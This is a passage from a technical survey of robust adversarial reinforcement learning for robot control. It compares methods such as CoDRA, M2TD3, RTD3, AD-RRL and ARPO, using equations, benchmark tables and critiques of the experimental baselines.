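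PA-AD can also replace SA-RL in ATLA, which gives PA-ATLA-PPO. Sun and colleagues argue that training the adversary may be the bottleneck in ATLA. To test this, they cut training by at least half, to two million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah and five million on Ant. They concluded that PA-ATLA-PPO produces robust agents faster.

Sun and colleagues also warn that an agent may adapt to the type of attacker it trains with. In their tests of the two agents, ATLA-PPO did better under SA-RL, the attack it had trained against, and PA-ATLA-PPO did better under PA-AD. PA-ATLA-PPO's advantage under PA-AD was much larger than ATLA-PPO's under SA-RL, so they consider PA-ATLA-PPO more robust.

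### Forces on the body

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) in 2017. Its adversary applies external forces to the robot instead of changing the agent's observations or actions. These forces can imitate disturbances that no change in torque reproduces, such as a sideways shove to the torso. The agent and adversary take turns as before, and the adversary receives the negative of the agent's reward.

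RARL's adversary often learns faster than the agent, as Lee and Lee note, and then pushes so hard that the agent can't improve. One reason is that toppling a robot is much easier than walking. Another is that a larger force usually does more damage, so an adversary that isn't penalized for using force will tend towards the strongest force it is allowed. If the robot falls within a few steps whatever it does, all its actions earn about the same reward and the agent has nothing to learn from. It also never reaches the later states in which it could practise walking.

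Tessler and colleagues found similar results for action attacks. Performance dropped when they gave the adversary most of the gradient steps, although their theory predicts no change for PR-MDP. The agent also received fewer updates in that experiment, so the adversary's strength may not fully explain the drop.

### Charging the adversary for force

Lee and Lee's remedy is to make the adversary pay for the force it uses. Their method, CoDRA (cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training), works with costs instead of rewards. Let $C$ be the discounted cost and $F$ the discounted sum of the squared forces:

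$$C = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big], \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\|f_t\|_2^2\Big]$$

The agent minimizes the ratio $C/F$ and the adversary maximizes it. Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, and the adversary, with weights $\psi$, then follows

$$\nabla_\psi \ln\frac{C}{F} = \frac{\nabla_\psi C}{C} - \frac{\nabla_\psi F}{F}$$

A stronger push pays only if it raises the cost by a larger percentage than it raises the squared force. Pushing 10% harder raises the squared force by 21%, so the cost must rise by more than 21%. The agent's gradient is $\nabla_\theta C/C$, which has the same direction as in ordinary training. (Lee and Lee ignore the agent's indirect influence on $F$.)

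CoDRA is built on DDPG, not TD3, and has a single critic for each quantity. $Q_C(s,a,f)$ estimates future cost and $Q_F(s,f)$ estimates future squared force. At every step, both critics move towards their Bellman targets, the agent moves down its gradient, and the adversary moves up

$$\frac{\nabla_\psi\,\overline{Q_C}}{|\overline{Q_C}|+1} - \frac{\nabla_\psi\,\overline{Q_F}}{|\overline{Q_F}|+1}$$

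The bars denote averages over the batch, and the update treats both denominators as constants. The absolute values keep a badly initialized critic from reversing a gradient, and the added 1 keeps the denominators away from zero.

That added 1 may matter more than it seems. Suppose the cost grows in proportion to the squared force, $C = c_0 + kF$, where $c_0$ is the cost without any push. The exact ratio is then $k + c_0/F$, which is largest when the adversary hardly pushes at all. With the 1 in both denominators, the adversary's gradient with respect to $F$ is positive whenever

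$$\frac{k}{c_0+kF+1} > \frac{1}{F+1}, \qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad k > c_0 + 1.$$

The condition does not depend on the force $F$, so the adversary's force either grows to its limit or shrinks to zero, depending on the units of cost and force. In this simple case the constant 1 sets the trade-off between cost and disturbance, although Lee and Lee say that CoDRA needs no parameter for this. A moderate push can be best for the adversary if the cost rises abruptly at some force, for instance because the robot falls.

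Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on two balancing tasks, with 100,000 training steps and 20 seeds. In InvertedPendulum, episodes always last 100 steps. InvertedDoublePendulum has a second pole on top of the first, and a fall ends the episode with a cost of 10. In the tests, they removed the learned adversaries and either applied a constant sideways force or changed the masses. On InvertedPendulum, the average costs were as follows, with lower values better:

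| Method | No disturbance | Constant force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| DDPG with randomized masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| DDPG with random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| PR-MDP | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| NR-MDP | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

CoDRA is not the best method in any column. Its results vary widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.92 around the undisturbed cost of 1.91. None of its differences from the best method is statistically significant in the force test or without a disturbance. RARL's unregulated adversary did no visible harm here.

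On InvertedDoublePendulum, CoDRA is clearly better. This table compares it with whichever of the other six methods had the lowest average cost, and the ± values are standard deviations over seeds:

| Test | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.08 ± 0.09 | 0.91 ± 0.90 (random forces) |
| Force of 2 | 0.62 ± 0.11 | 2.54 ± 1.45 (random forces) |
| Force of 4 | 2.63 ± 0.74 | 5.13 ± 1.47 (RARL) |
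| Force of 6 | 7.29 ± 1.20 | 8.01 ± 0.91 (RARL) |
| Average over changed masses | 0.89 ± 0.71 | 1.28 ± 1.16 (random forces) |

At a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA and in 54% to 100% with the main baselines. CoDRA's advantage shrank at a force of 6, above the adversary's training limit of 5. Averaged over changed masses, the methods did not differ significantly. With the lower pole's mass halved and the upper pole's doubled, CoDRA's cost was 6.17, far above PR-MDP's 1.65.

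Lee and Lee suggest that CoDRA helps most where an unregulated adversary would be most destructive. Another possible explanation is the double pendulum's fall penalty, which makes the cost jump at a certain force and so gives CoDRA's adversary an incentive to push that hard. Lee and Lee don't report how much force the adversary learned to apply on each task, which would help to decide between these explanations.

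The comparison with RARL is also uneven. RARL's players took turns in blocks of ten episodes, so its agent learned during only about half of the training, whereas CoDRA updated its agent at every step. The random forces were also not matched to the adversary's limits. Their standard deviation was 3 on both tasks, so about 40% of them exceeded the adversary's limit of 2.5 on the single pendulum, and about 10% exceeded its limit of 5 on the double pendulum. Smaller random forces might have made a stronger baseline, particularly on the single pendulum.

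## Preparing for changed dynamics

None of the adversaries described so far changes the robot's masses or the grip of the floor. Preparing for such changes requires a description of which dynamics are possible. The robust Markov decision process provides one by replacing the single transition law $P$ with a set $\mathcal U(s,a)$ of possible laws. The worst-case value of a policy $\mu$ then satisfies

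$$V(s) = \min_{P\,\in\,\mathcal U(s,\mu(s))}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[r(s,\mu(s),s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

where the reward may depend on the next state.

### Why this minimum is harder to find

An adversary that changes actions on Walker2d picks six numbers per step, and the critic can already score each choice. An adversary that changes the dynamics has much more to specify, because a transition law gives a probability to every state the robot might reach next. The critic $Q(s,a)$ can't rank different laws if all its training data came from one of them. An algorithm therefore needs either a simulator that can run other laws or an assumption about how far the next state could be from the observed one.

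Another difficulty is that the Bellman equation above lets the adversary pick a new law at every step, whereas a physical parameter $\phi$, such as friction, usually stays the same for a whole episode. Suppose a robot alternates between two kinds of step. One earns 1 on a floor with good grip and 0 on a slippery floor, and the other earns the reverse. On any fixed floor, the robot earns a reward every second step, so at a discount of 0.9 its value is at least $0.9/(1-0.81) \approx 4.7$. An adversary that can change the floor at every step reduces the value to zero.

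The fixed floor is the realistic case, but it breaks rectangularity, the condition that lets an algorithm minimize one step at a time. Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025) note in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning* that solving robust decision processes without rectangularity is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient algorithm solves all of them.

### M2TD3

Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, built a version of TD3 for the fixed case. They assume a simulator that can run any $\phi$ in a known range, and a real robot whose $\phi$ is somewhere in that range but unknown. One example is a controller for mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly from each other. Their method, M2TD3 (max-min TD3), gives the critic $\phi$ as an extra input:

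$$Q(s,a,\phi) = r_\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[Q(s',\mu(s'),\phi)\big]$$

The same $\phi$ appears on both sides, so the critic estimates the return with $\phi$ held fixed. An earlier method, M3DDPG, instead takes a minimum over $\phi$ at the next state. In the example with the two floors, its critic's estimate would include only the first reward.

A round of M2TD3 goes like this:

1. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a $\phi$ and sets the simulator to it. The agent acts with exploration noise, and every stored transition includes $\phi$.
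2. The algorithm draws 100 transitions and moves both critics towards $y = r+\gamma\min_i Q_i'(s',\mu'(s')+n,\phi+m)$. Here $n$ is TD3's smoothing noise, and $m$ is similar noise that smooths the critic across nearby values of $\phi$. (The pseudocode omits $\gamma$, but the main text includes it.)
3. Every second round, it takes five candidate values $\hat\phi_1,\dots,\hat\phi_5$ and computes the average of $Q_1(s,\mu(s),\hat\phi_k)$ over the batch for each. The lowest average marks the current worst case.
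4. It moves the actor's weights uphill on that average and the worst candidate downhill, both by one gradient step.

M2TD3's search needs little compute because it takes one step on at most three numbers that all states share, whereas OA-TD3 runs a separate PGD search for every state in the batch. It is harder to train a critic that is accurate over the whole range of $\phi$ and to keep up with a worst case that changes as the policy improves.

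The actor and the candidate are updated simultaneously because updating them in turn can fail even on simple problems. In an example from Tanabe and colleagues, the agent picks $u$ to maximize $v^2-u^2+\alpha uv$ and the adversary picks $v$ to minimize it. The agent's best reply is $u=\alpha v/2$ and the adversary's is $v=-\alpha u/2$. With $\alpha = 4$, each exchange of best replies multiplies $u$ by −4, so both players move further from the solution at zero. If they instead take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, their distance from zero shrinks by about 11% per step.

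### Keeping the search from settling

A walking robot may slip on a smooth floor and trip on a rough one, so its return can be low at both ends of the friction range. A single search that started at the smooth end would stay there, so the actor would learn to cope with slipping but still perform poorly on rough floors.

M2TD3 keeps five candidates for the worst $\phi$ instead of one. It replaces a candidate with a random value if that candidate comes within 0.1 of another or is the worst of the five less than about 5% of the time. It tracks how often each candidate is the worst using a running average that reacts faster after short episodes, because an early fall suggests that the robot has just met a bad $\phi$. Each update counts for 2% of the average after an episode of 50 steps, compared with 0.1% after a full episode of 1,000.

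The choice of $\phi$ during data collection determines which states enter the average in step 3. For the first 100,000 steps, M2TD3 draws $\phi$ uniformly, so that the critic is trained on the whole range. After that, it draws values around the candidates, mostly around those that are often the worst, with a spread that shrinks from 50% to 5% of the range by the middle of training. This concentrates the data on states that the robot reaches in bad conditions. Without it, the average would include many states that the robot visits only when $\phi$ is favorable.

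During training on HalfCheetah, the worst-case friction value switched among 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0. The candidate in use was near 0.1 or 4.0 early on and near 0.5 later, so the search followed the worst case.

Tanabe and colleagues tested some of these techniques on InvertedPendulum with an unknown pole mass. The worst-case return was 822 ± 113 with five candidates, 577 ± 129 with one, and 541 ± 145 when rarely chosen candidates were not replaced. They call these contributions significant, but both gaps are only about 1.5 combined standard errors. Not replacing candidates that were too close together raised the return slightly, to 907.

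### M2TD3's results in 2022

Tanabe and colleagues built 19 tasks with one to three unknown parameters and trained each method ten times, for two to five million steps. They then ran every policy on an evenly spaced grid of 10, 100 or 1,000 parameter settings. For seven of the tasks, the table gives the average return over the grid, followed by the return at the worst grid point.

| Task and unknown parameters | TD3, default physics only | TD3 with domain randomization | M2TD3 |
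|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, torso mass | 2,760 / 2,220 | 5,250 / 3,510 | 4,510 / 3,840 |
| Ant, torso and one leg's mass | 2,280 / 1,590 | 6,320 / 1,640 | 5,440 / 4,130 |
| HalfCheetah, friction 0.1 to 4 | 2,790 / −340 | 5,930 / 3,190 | 3,890 / 3,140 |
| HalfCheetah, friction 0.1 to 3 | 3,730 / 30 | 8,110 / 6,760 | 6,000 / 5,270 |
| Hopper, friction | 2,390 / 400 | 2,570 / 528 | 2,680 / 621 |
| InvertedPendulum, pole mass | 734 / 24 | 932 / 318 | 966 / 822 |
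| Walker, friction | 3,120 / 680 | 3,590 / 2,190 | 3,700 / 2,830 |

M2TD3 has a higher worst-case return than domain randomization on 13 of the 19 tasks, but a lower average return on 13. Seven of its worst-case leads exceed two combined standard errors. Its only clear worst-case loss is on HalfCheetah with the narrower friction range, where domain randomization scores almost 1,500 points higher.

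No other policy could beat an exact maximin solution in the worst case, so that defeat shows how far M2TD3 can be from one. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that max-min training is harder to optimize than training on an average, so when returns vary little across the range, a policy optimized well for the average also has a better worst case. They also tried a softer version of M2TD3 that trains the actor on a weighted mix of all five candidates. The softer version had the higher worst-case return on nine tasks, and M2TD3 did on ten.

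The other baselines are less informative. RARL's adversary normally pushes on the robot's body, but here it chose $\phi$ and took turns with the agent. RARL's average return on Ant with an unknown torso mass was −820, so it had not learned to walk. M3DDPG did better, but both it and this version of RARL used DDPG, so Tanabe and colleagues also ran their own method on DDPG. On Walker with unknown friction, the worst-case returns were 90 for RARL, 890 for M3DDPG, 1,190 for the DDPG version of M2TD3 and 2,830 for M2TD3 itself. Most of M2TD3's lead over the two older methods on this task came from replacing DDPG with TD3.

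### RTD3 and a ball of transition laws

M2TD3 requires a $\phi$ that can be set, which rules out problems such as stock trading, where there is only one recorded market history. Lu and colleagues developed RTD3 (robust TD3) for allocating money among stocks. It learns from transitions under a single reference law $\hat P$ and trains a policy to be robust to every law within a distance $\ell$ of $\hat P$.

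The distance they start from is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Let $f(y) = r(s,a,y)+\gamma V(y)$ be the value of landing in state $y$. Searching over every distribution in the ball is hopeless, but the problem has a dual form with a single unknown number, $\lambda$:

$$\min_{P\text{ within }\ell\text{ of }\hat P}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[f(y)] = \max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\ell+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P}\Big[\min_y\big(f(y)+\lambda\|x-y\|\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

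It is easy to see why the right side can never be too high. Take any $P$ in the ball, and pair each reference state $x$ with the state $y$ to which $P$ moves it, so that the average distance is at most $\ell$. For any $\lambda\ge 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(y)] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[f(y)+\lambda\|x-y\|\big]-\lambda\ell \ge \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_y\big(f(y)+\lambda\|x-y\|\big)\Big]-\lambda\ell$$

By the duality theorem, the gap is zero at the best $\lambda$. One can think of $\lambda$ as the adversary's penalty per unit of distance.

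Suppose the reference law always leads to a state worth 10, and a state worth 4 lies at a distance of 2. With $\ell = 0.5$, the adversary can move a quarter of the probability to the worse state, which lowers the expected value to 8.5. The dual expression, $-0.5\lambda+\min(10,\,4+2\lambda)$, peaks at $\lambda = 3$, where it also equals 8.5.

The minimum over $y$ is still difficult with a neural critic. Lu and colleagues therefore use the Sinkhorn distance, which adds an entropy term and turns the hard minimum into a soft one. With a chosen distribution $q$ of candidate states and a smoothing strength $\zeta$, the target becomes

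$$\max_{\lambda>0}\Big\{-\lambda\ell-\lambda\zeta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\exp\Big(-\frac{f(y)+\lambda\|x-y\|}{\lambda\zeta}\Big)\Big]\Big\}$$

As $\zeta$ shrinks, this approaches the Wasserstein version. The choice of $q$ matters because states that $q$ almost never produces have little effect on the target, however bad they are.

### The changed TD3 update

1. The algorithm draws stored transitions $(s,a,s')$, all collected under the reference law.
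2. Around each $s'$ it generates candidate next states $y_j$. Some lie close to $s'$, some cover the whole of $q$, and some can represent extreme events.
3. It values each candidate as $f(y_j) = r(s,a,y_j)+\gamma\min_i Q_i'(y_j,\mu'(y_j))$, without TD3's smoothing noise.
4. It finds the best $\lambda$ for each transition by Newton's method, starting from the value it stored last time, and moves both critics towards the result.
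5. At intervals, it updates the actor and the target networks.

RTD3 must be able to compute the reward for next states that never occurred, because step 3 does not use the stored reward. This is easy for a portfolio, whose gain can be calculated from the prices. A version for Walker2d would also need a rule for which candidate states end the episode.

Step 4 is biased because the dual form uses one $\lambda$ for all the next states that can follow $(s,a)$, but the algorithm fits $\lambda$ to the single next state observed. In effect, the adversary gets the same budget for each outcome and can't concentrate it on the outcomes where it does the most harm. If the earlier example had a second, equally likely next state that was also worth 10 but far from anything bad, the true worst case would still be 8.5, because the adversary could use its whole budget on the first state. Fitting $\lambda$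 separately would give 8.5 for the first state and about 10 for the second, so the average target would be 9.25. Lu and colleagues estimated this bias for a related algorithm on S&P 500 data and found it small compared with the total penalty for robustness.

The exact robust operator is provably a contraction, but this doesn't guarantee that RTD3 converges, because its critic estimates the worst-case value of the current policy while the actor is still changing.

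The actor also gets an entropy bonus. It outputs portfolio weights $w$ that sum to one, and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[Q_1(s,w)+\beta H(w)\big],\qquad w=\mu(s),\quad H(w) = -\sum_i w_i\ln w_i$$

The entropy bonus encourages exploration and keeps the actor from putting everything into one stock. An even split across ten stocks has an entropy of 2.3, and a single-stock portfolio has an entropy of zero. Diversification also protects against bad surprises, so a fair test of the robust target has to give ordinary TD3 the same bonus. Lu and colleagues also change the exploration noise in RTD3 so that it drifts slowly, because independent noise at every step would cause constant trading and add trading costs.

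A small gambling game gives a clearer view of the target alone. Lu and colleagues used it to test RDQN, which has the same kind of target but a short list of actions and no actor. The agent sees a number between 0 and 1, and bets that the next one will be higher or lower, or doesn't bet. Losses count five times as much as gains. The agent estimates the game's probabilities from five samples, trains on that estimate, and then plays the real game. These are the average rewards per step over 100 repetitions, where a near-optimal player would earn about 0.073:

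| Method | Mean | Worst 5% of games start at | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 0.032 | −0.110 | 0.062 |
| RDQN, radius 0.05 | 0.031 | −0.076 | 0.051 |
| RDQN, radius 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.049 |
| RDQN, radius 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.025 |

With a radius of 0.1, the robust agent avoided the bad games and had the best mean, although its median was lower than DQN's. Doubling the radius reduced that mean by almost half. When gains and losses counted equally, RDQN had no advantage over DQN.

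### A range of physics or a ball

If a simulator can run any $\phi$, an engineer can choose a range with a physical meaning, such as a torso weight between 0.1 and 3 units, and check the finished policy across it. A radius in state space is much harder to choose for a robot, because it mixes metres, radians and speeds. The ball of that radius also contains transition laws that no robot could follow, such as one in which a knee jumps to a new angle while the rest of the leg stays still.

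The ball is also rectangular, so if it is large enough to include a slightly heavier torso, it lets an adversary make the torso heavy at one step and light at the next. Unlike M2TD3, though, it covers small changes that nobody thought to define as a parameter.

### Domain randomization with PPO

DR-PPO needs a simulator with adjustable physics but no search. It draws a random $\phi$ for each training episode and otherwise runs ordinary PPO, which maximizes the average return over the range:

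$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\;\Big|\;\phi\Big]\Big]$$

An average gives little weight to rare failures. On a grid of 100 settings, losing 4,000 points at one setting lowers the average by only 40, so a change that also gains 50 points at every other setting still raises the average. Tanabe and colleagues' results on Ant with two unknown masses are an example. Domain randomization has the best average, 6,320, but scores only 1,640 at the worst setting. M2TD3 averages 880 points less but scores 2,490 points more at the worst setting. Their domain randomization baseline used TD3, but its objective is still the average return.

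Domain randomization still protects the worst case to some extent. On most of the 19 tasks, its worst-case performance was far better than that of TD3 trained only on the default physics. Maximizing the average also deals with the worst case if failures are common enough to affect the average, or if one way of walking suits the whole range of physics.

Random physics also makes PPO's critic less accurate. The critic $V(s)$ doesn't receive $\phi$, so it predicts roughly the average return over all the floors on which the robot might be in state $s$. On a slippery floor, the return is lower than predicted whatever the robot does. Like the offset in OA-PPO's mixed signal, this error cancels on average but adds noise to the gradient. Giving $\phi$ to the critic during training would remove much of this noise, and the actor still wouldn't need $\phi$ afterwards.

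### AD-RRL: generating bad trajectories

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) introduces AD-RRL, which trains the policy on harmful trajectories without changing the simulator. It learns a model of the robot's trajectories and generates the harmful ones from it. AD-RRL updates the policy with A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method like PPO but without the clipped objective. PPO could replace A2C, since the generator doesn't depend on the update rule.

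The objective is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of trajectories. If ten equally likely trajectories have returns of 1 to 10, the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is 1.5. It can also be written as a minimum over weights $\xi$ on trajectories $\tau$ with return $Z(\tau)$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\xi\;\mathbb{E}_\tau[\xi(\tau)Z(\tau)],\qquad 0\le\xi(\tau)\le 1/\alpha,\quad \mathbb{E}_\tau[\xi(\tau)] = 1$$

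In the example, the adversary gives the two worst trajectories a weight of 5 and the others zero. CVaR is linked to robustness because making some trajectories more likely has the same effect as changing the dynamics, with a limit on the total change over the trajectory instead of at each step. The adversary can't produce a trajectory that originally had zero probability.

To sample such trajectories, Foffano and colleagues use a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in $N$ small steps until a plausible trajectory remains. They build on PolyGRAD, an earlier method that trains policies on ordinary trajectories from such a model. AD-RRL adds a second network that predicts a trajectory's return, and shifts each denoising step against the gradient $g_i$ of that prediction:

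$$\tau_{i-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(m_i-c_i\Sigma_i g_i,\;\Sigma_i\big),\qquad c_i = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{N\,g_i^\top\Sigma_i g_i}}$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's usual mean and $\Sigma_i$ is its covariance. The formula makes every shift $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)/N}$ standard deviations long, or 0.3 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and $N = 50$ steps. The shift applies only to the states, while the actions still follow the policy. In a generated trajectory, the robot might therefore slip after normal torques.

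Foffano and colleagues choose $c_i$ to keep the weight $\xi$ below $1/\alpha$, but their proof covers only the centre of each shifted Gaussian. The ratio between two Gaussians with different means has no upper limit, and half of the samples at each step exceed the intended bound, so $\alpha$ controls the adversary's strength only roughly. The trajectories are also just ten steps long, starting from states in the stored data. If the return network counts only those ten steps, the adversary gains nothing extra from causing a stumble that leads to a fall later.

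### AD-RRL against M2TD3, DR-PPO and PPO

Foffano and colleagues trained every method for 1.5 million steps on five MuJoCo tasks. The table gives nominal returns with standard errors. In Reacher, an arm moves towards a target, and a perfect score would be zero.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Reacher | InvertedPendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3,280 ± 14 | 4,126 ± 247 | 4,358 ± 187 | −4.0 ± 0.1 | 1,000 ± 0 |
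| PolyGRAD | 3,347 ± 52 | 3,879 ± 626 | 3,489 ± 457 | −4.5 ± 0.1 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| M2TD3 | 362 ± 14 | 3,117 ± 55 | 2,948 ± 599 | −21.3 ± 5.8 | 635 ± 192 |
| DR-PPO | 2,316 ± 482 | 2,429 ± 559 | 2,385 ± 589 | −15.8 ± 1.4 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| PPO | 2,999 ± 432 | 2,408 ± 546 | 1,894 ± 349 | −5.2 ± 0.6 | 1,000 ± 0 |

AD-RRL clearly beats PPO on HalfCheetah and Walker, but PolyGRAD, which has no adversary, achieves 86% of that gain on HalfCheetah and 65% on Walker. AD-RRL leads PolyGRAD by more than two combined standard errors only on Reacher. The diffusion model probably accounts for most of the improvement over PPO, and the adversary does not seem to lower nominal return. The PPO baseline is also weak on Walker compared with CleanRL's PPO, which reached about 3,750 there after two million steps.

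To test changed dynamics, Foffano and colleagues varied one physical parameter at a time: mass, friction and gravity for Hopper and HalfCheetah, mass and friction for Walker, motor strength for Reacher, and gravity and the two masses for InvertedPendulum. AD-RRL's return curves are mostly level with or above those of the other methods. Among these, PolyGRAD starts slightly higher than AD-RRL on Hopper but loses more as the physics changes. These results are better evidence that the adversary helps than the nominal scores are. AD-RRL's return also drops under extreme changes, such as a very heavy cart in InvertedPendulum. Foffano and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely produces such cases because its trajectories must remain plausible under the original physics.

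Ordinary PPO performed surprisingly well in these tests, while DR-PPO did worse than AD-RRL throughout. DR-PPO had trained on random masses and friction but never on changed gravity, so the gravity tests fall outside its training range. None of the tests changed two parameters together, although domain randomization failed badly on Ant under that condition.

M2TD3's scores need the most caution. Its nominal return of 362 on Hopper means the robot falls over early, yet Tanabe and colleagues measured an average of 2,680 across the whole friction range after two million steps. The choice of training range may explain part of the gap. In Tanabe and colleagues' Hopper tasks with two or three unknown parameters, the torso mass varies from 0.1 to 3.0, which excludes the default of 3.53. If Foffano and colleagues used one of those settings, their nominal test was outside M2TD3's training range.

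Foffano and colleagues also trained M2TD3, DR-PPO and PPO for three million steps, twice as many as AD-RRL. On Walker, M2TD3 then matched AD-RRL's nominal return and outperformed AD-RRL under altered physics, but it remained stuck on Hopper. DR-PPO became less robust on both Walker and Hopper with the extra training, a decline that Foffano and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

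## What robustness costs in nominal return

M2TD3 usually had a higher worst-case return than its baseline but a somewhat lower average return, whereas OA-TD3 and SA-PPO often beat their baselines even without an attack. Researchers disagree about whether robustness has to reduce nominal return. One view is that a policy prepared for the worst case must forgo some return when nothing goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues proved that there may be no single best policy under observation attacks, which lends this view some support.

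Li, Lv and colleagues argue in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2026) that in most practical tasks the same policy can be best with and without observation attacks. They attribute the losses in nominal return to training that gets stuck before finding that policy.

### When one policy is best at both

Their argument uses a restricted form of the SA-MDP, the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP). In it, the adversary may replace the true state $s$ only with a false state that has the same optimal action. Let $\mu^*$ be the optimal policy without an adversary and $V^*$ its value. For any policy $\pi$,

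$$V^{\pi}_{\text{adv}}(s) \;\le\; V^{\pi}(s) \;\le\; V^*(s) \;=\; V^{\mu^*}_{\text{adv}}(s)$$

The first inequality holds because the adversary can leave the observation unchanged, and the second because $\mu^*$ is optimal. The equality holds because $\mu^*$ takes the same action whether it observes the true state or any allowed false one. So $\mu^*$ also has the highest worst-case value, and robustness is achieved without any loss of nominal return.

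The three-state example from Zhang and colleagues violates this condition because the adversary can show a state that calls for a different action. The condition is fairly mild for an agent that chooses among a few discrete actions, since similar states usually call for the same action, but it is much stricter for torques. If the best ankle torque is −2 times the tilt, a tilt error of 0.05 changes the torque by 0.1, so any error in the tilt reading violates the condition. The loss in nominal return may still be small where the return varies smoothly with the action, but it can be large near a fall. The robot experiments use the usual box of radius $\epsilon$ around each reading, which does not necessarily satisfy the condition.

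The argument also doesn't apply to attacks on actions. The motor with a circuit breaker has one best setting, just under 0.9, whatever its sensor reads. A controller that always uses this setting can ignore the sensor and earn almost 9 with or without false readings. If an attacker can shift the action by up to 0.2, the best setting drops to just under 0.7, which earns almost 7 without an attack. Preparing for these attacks therefore lowers the nominal value by about 2 points, however well the training works.

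### Training only against the strongest adversary

To measure the cost in practice, Li, Lv and colleagues trained PPO on the worst-case objective alone, a method they call adversarially robust policy optimization (ARPO). The PPO version of ARPO collects its data without an attack. For each recorded action, PGD then searches for the false reading that lowers PPO's clipped objective the most, by making a good action less likely or a bad one more likely. The actor maximizes the objective at those readings. This resembles RADIAL-PPO's adversarial loss, but it uses a gradient search instead of certified bounds and leaves out the ordinary PPO objective. Because the search considers one step at a time, it only approximates the strongest adversary in the theory.

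Nominal return was lower than standard PPO's by 32% on Hopper, 55% on Walker2d (the paper prints 56%), 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant. The lowest return under six attacks (Random, Critic, MAD, RS, and the learned attacks SA-RL and PA-AD) rose from 79 to 1,001 on Hopper, from 336 to 1,270 on Walker2d, from −213 to 1,079 on HalfCheetah and from −3,107 to 1,648 on Ant.

Some details of these results don't fit the idea that the policies trade nominal return for robustness. On Hopper, the ARPO policy scored 2,101 with correct readings and 3,156 under the Critic attack. A policy that scores 50% higher when its sensor readings are falsified has not found a good compromise. On Humanoid, ARPO scored 551 without an attack, 89% less than PPO's 5,227, and it also scored lower than PPO under the RS attack, with 522 compared with 910.

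### A trap with two states

Li, Lv and colleagues suggest that the strongest adversary adds poor stationary points, which are policies that no small change improves. They use a two-state example to prove that this can happen. The states are here called low and high, and the actions work and rest. The discount factor is 0.9, and the adversary can show the agent either state at any time.

| State and action | Reward | Chance of being in the high state next |
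|---|---|---|
| Low, work | −0.45 | 30% |
| Low, rest | −0.10 | 1% |
| High, work | 0.50 | 80% |
| High, rest | 0.50 | 1% |

The best policy works in both states and has a value of 1.03 averaged over the two starting states. Because the best action is the same in both, no false reading can hurt this policy, and the example satisfies the ISA-MDP condition.

Suppose training starts from a policy that always rests, which has an average value of −0.65. Without an adversary, the agent can first learn to work in the high state, which raises the value to 0.23, and then to work in the low state as well, which raises it to 1.03.

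The adversary blocks the first stage. If the agent works only when it sees the high state, the adversary shows it the wrong state every time. The agent then works in the low state and rests in the high one, which is the worst policy, with a value of −2.09. To leave the adversary nothing to exploit, the agent has to work equally often in both states. As it works more often, the value first falls to about −0.94, when it works a third of the time, and then rises to 1.03. Gradient ascent from the resting policy never gets past this drop. In the paper's simulation of a simple ISA-MDP, about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor stationary point.

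The example shows that an adversary can create a trap even when a policy could be robust without losing nominal return. It isn't evidence that this happened with the robots, and the paper's landscapes for its methods are illustrations, not measurements on the robots.

### What the convergence theorem covers

The paper also proves that ARPO converges, though only to a stationary point. Over $K$ updates, the slope of the worst-case value satisfies

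$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\big\|\nabla_\theta V_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)\big\|^2 \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Delta L}{K}} + \frac{2M^2e}{c}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the starting policy's worst-case value and the best achievable one, and $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradient. $L$ and $M$ bound how fast the gradients change, $e$ is the error left by the adversary's search, and $c$ is the curvature of the adversary's problem. More updates shrink the first term but not the second, so an inexact search for the worst reading leaves a permanent error. A small gradient means only that training has almost stopped, which can happen at a poor stationary point as well as at the best policy. Ordinary policy gradients converge to stationary points at the same rate, so the theorem doesn't explain why ARPO finds worse ones.

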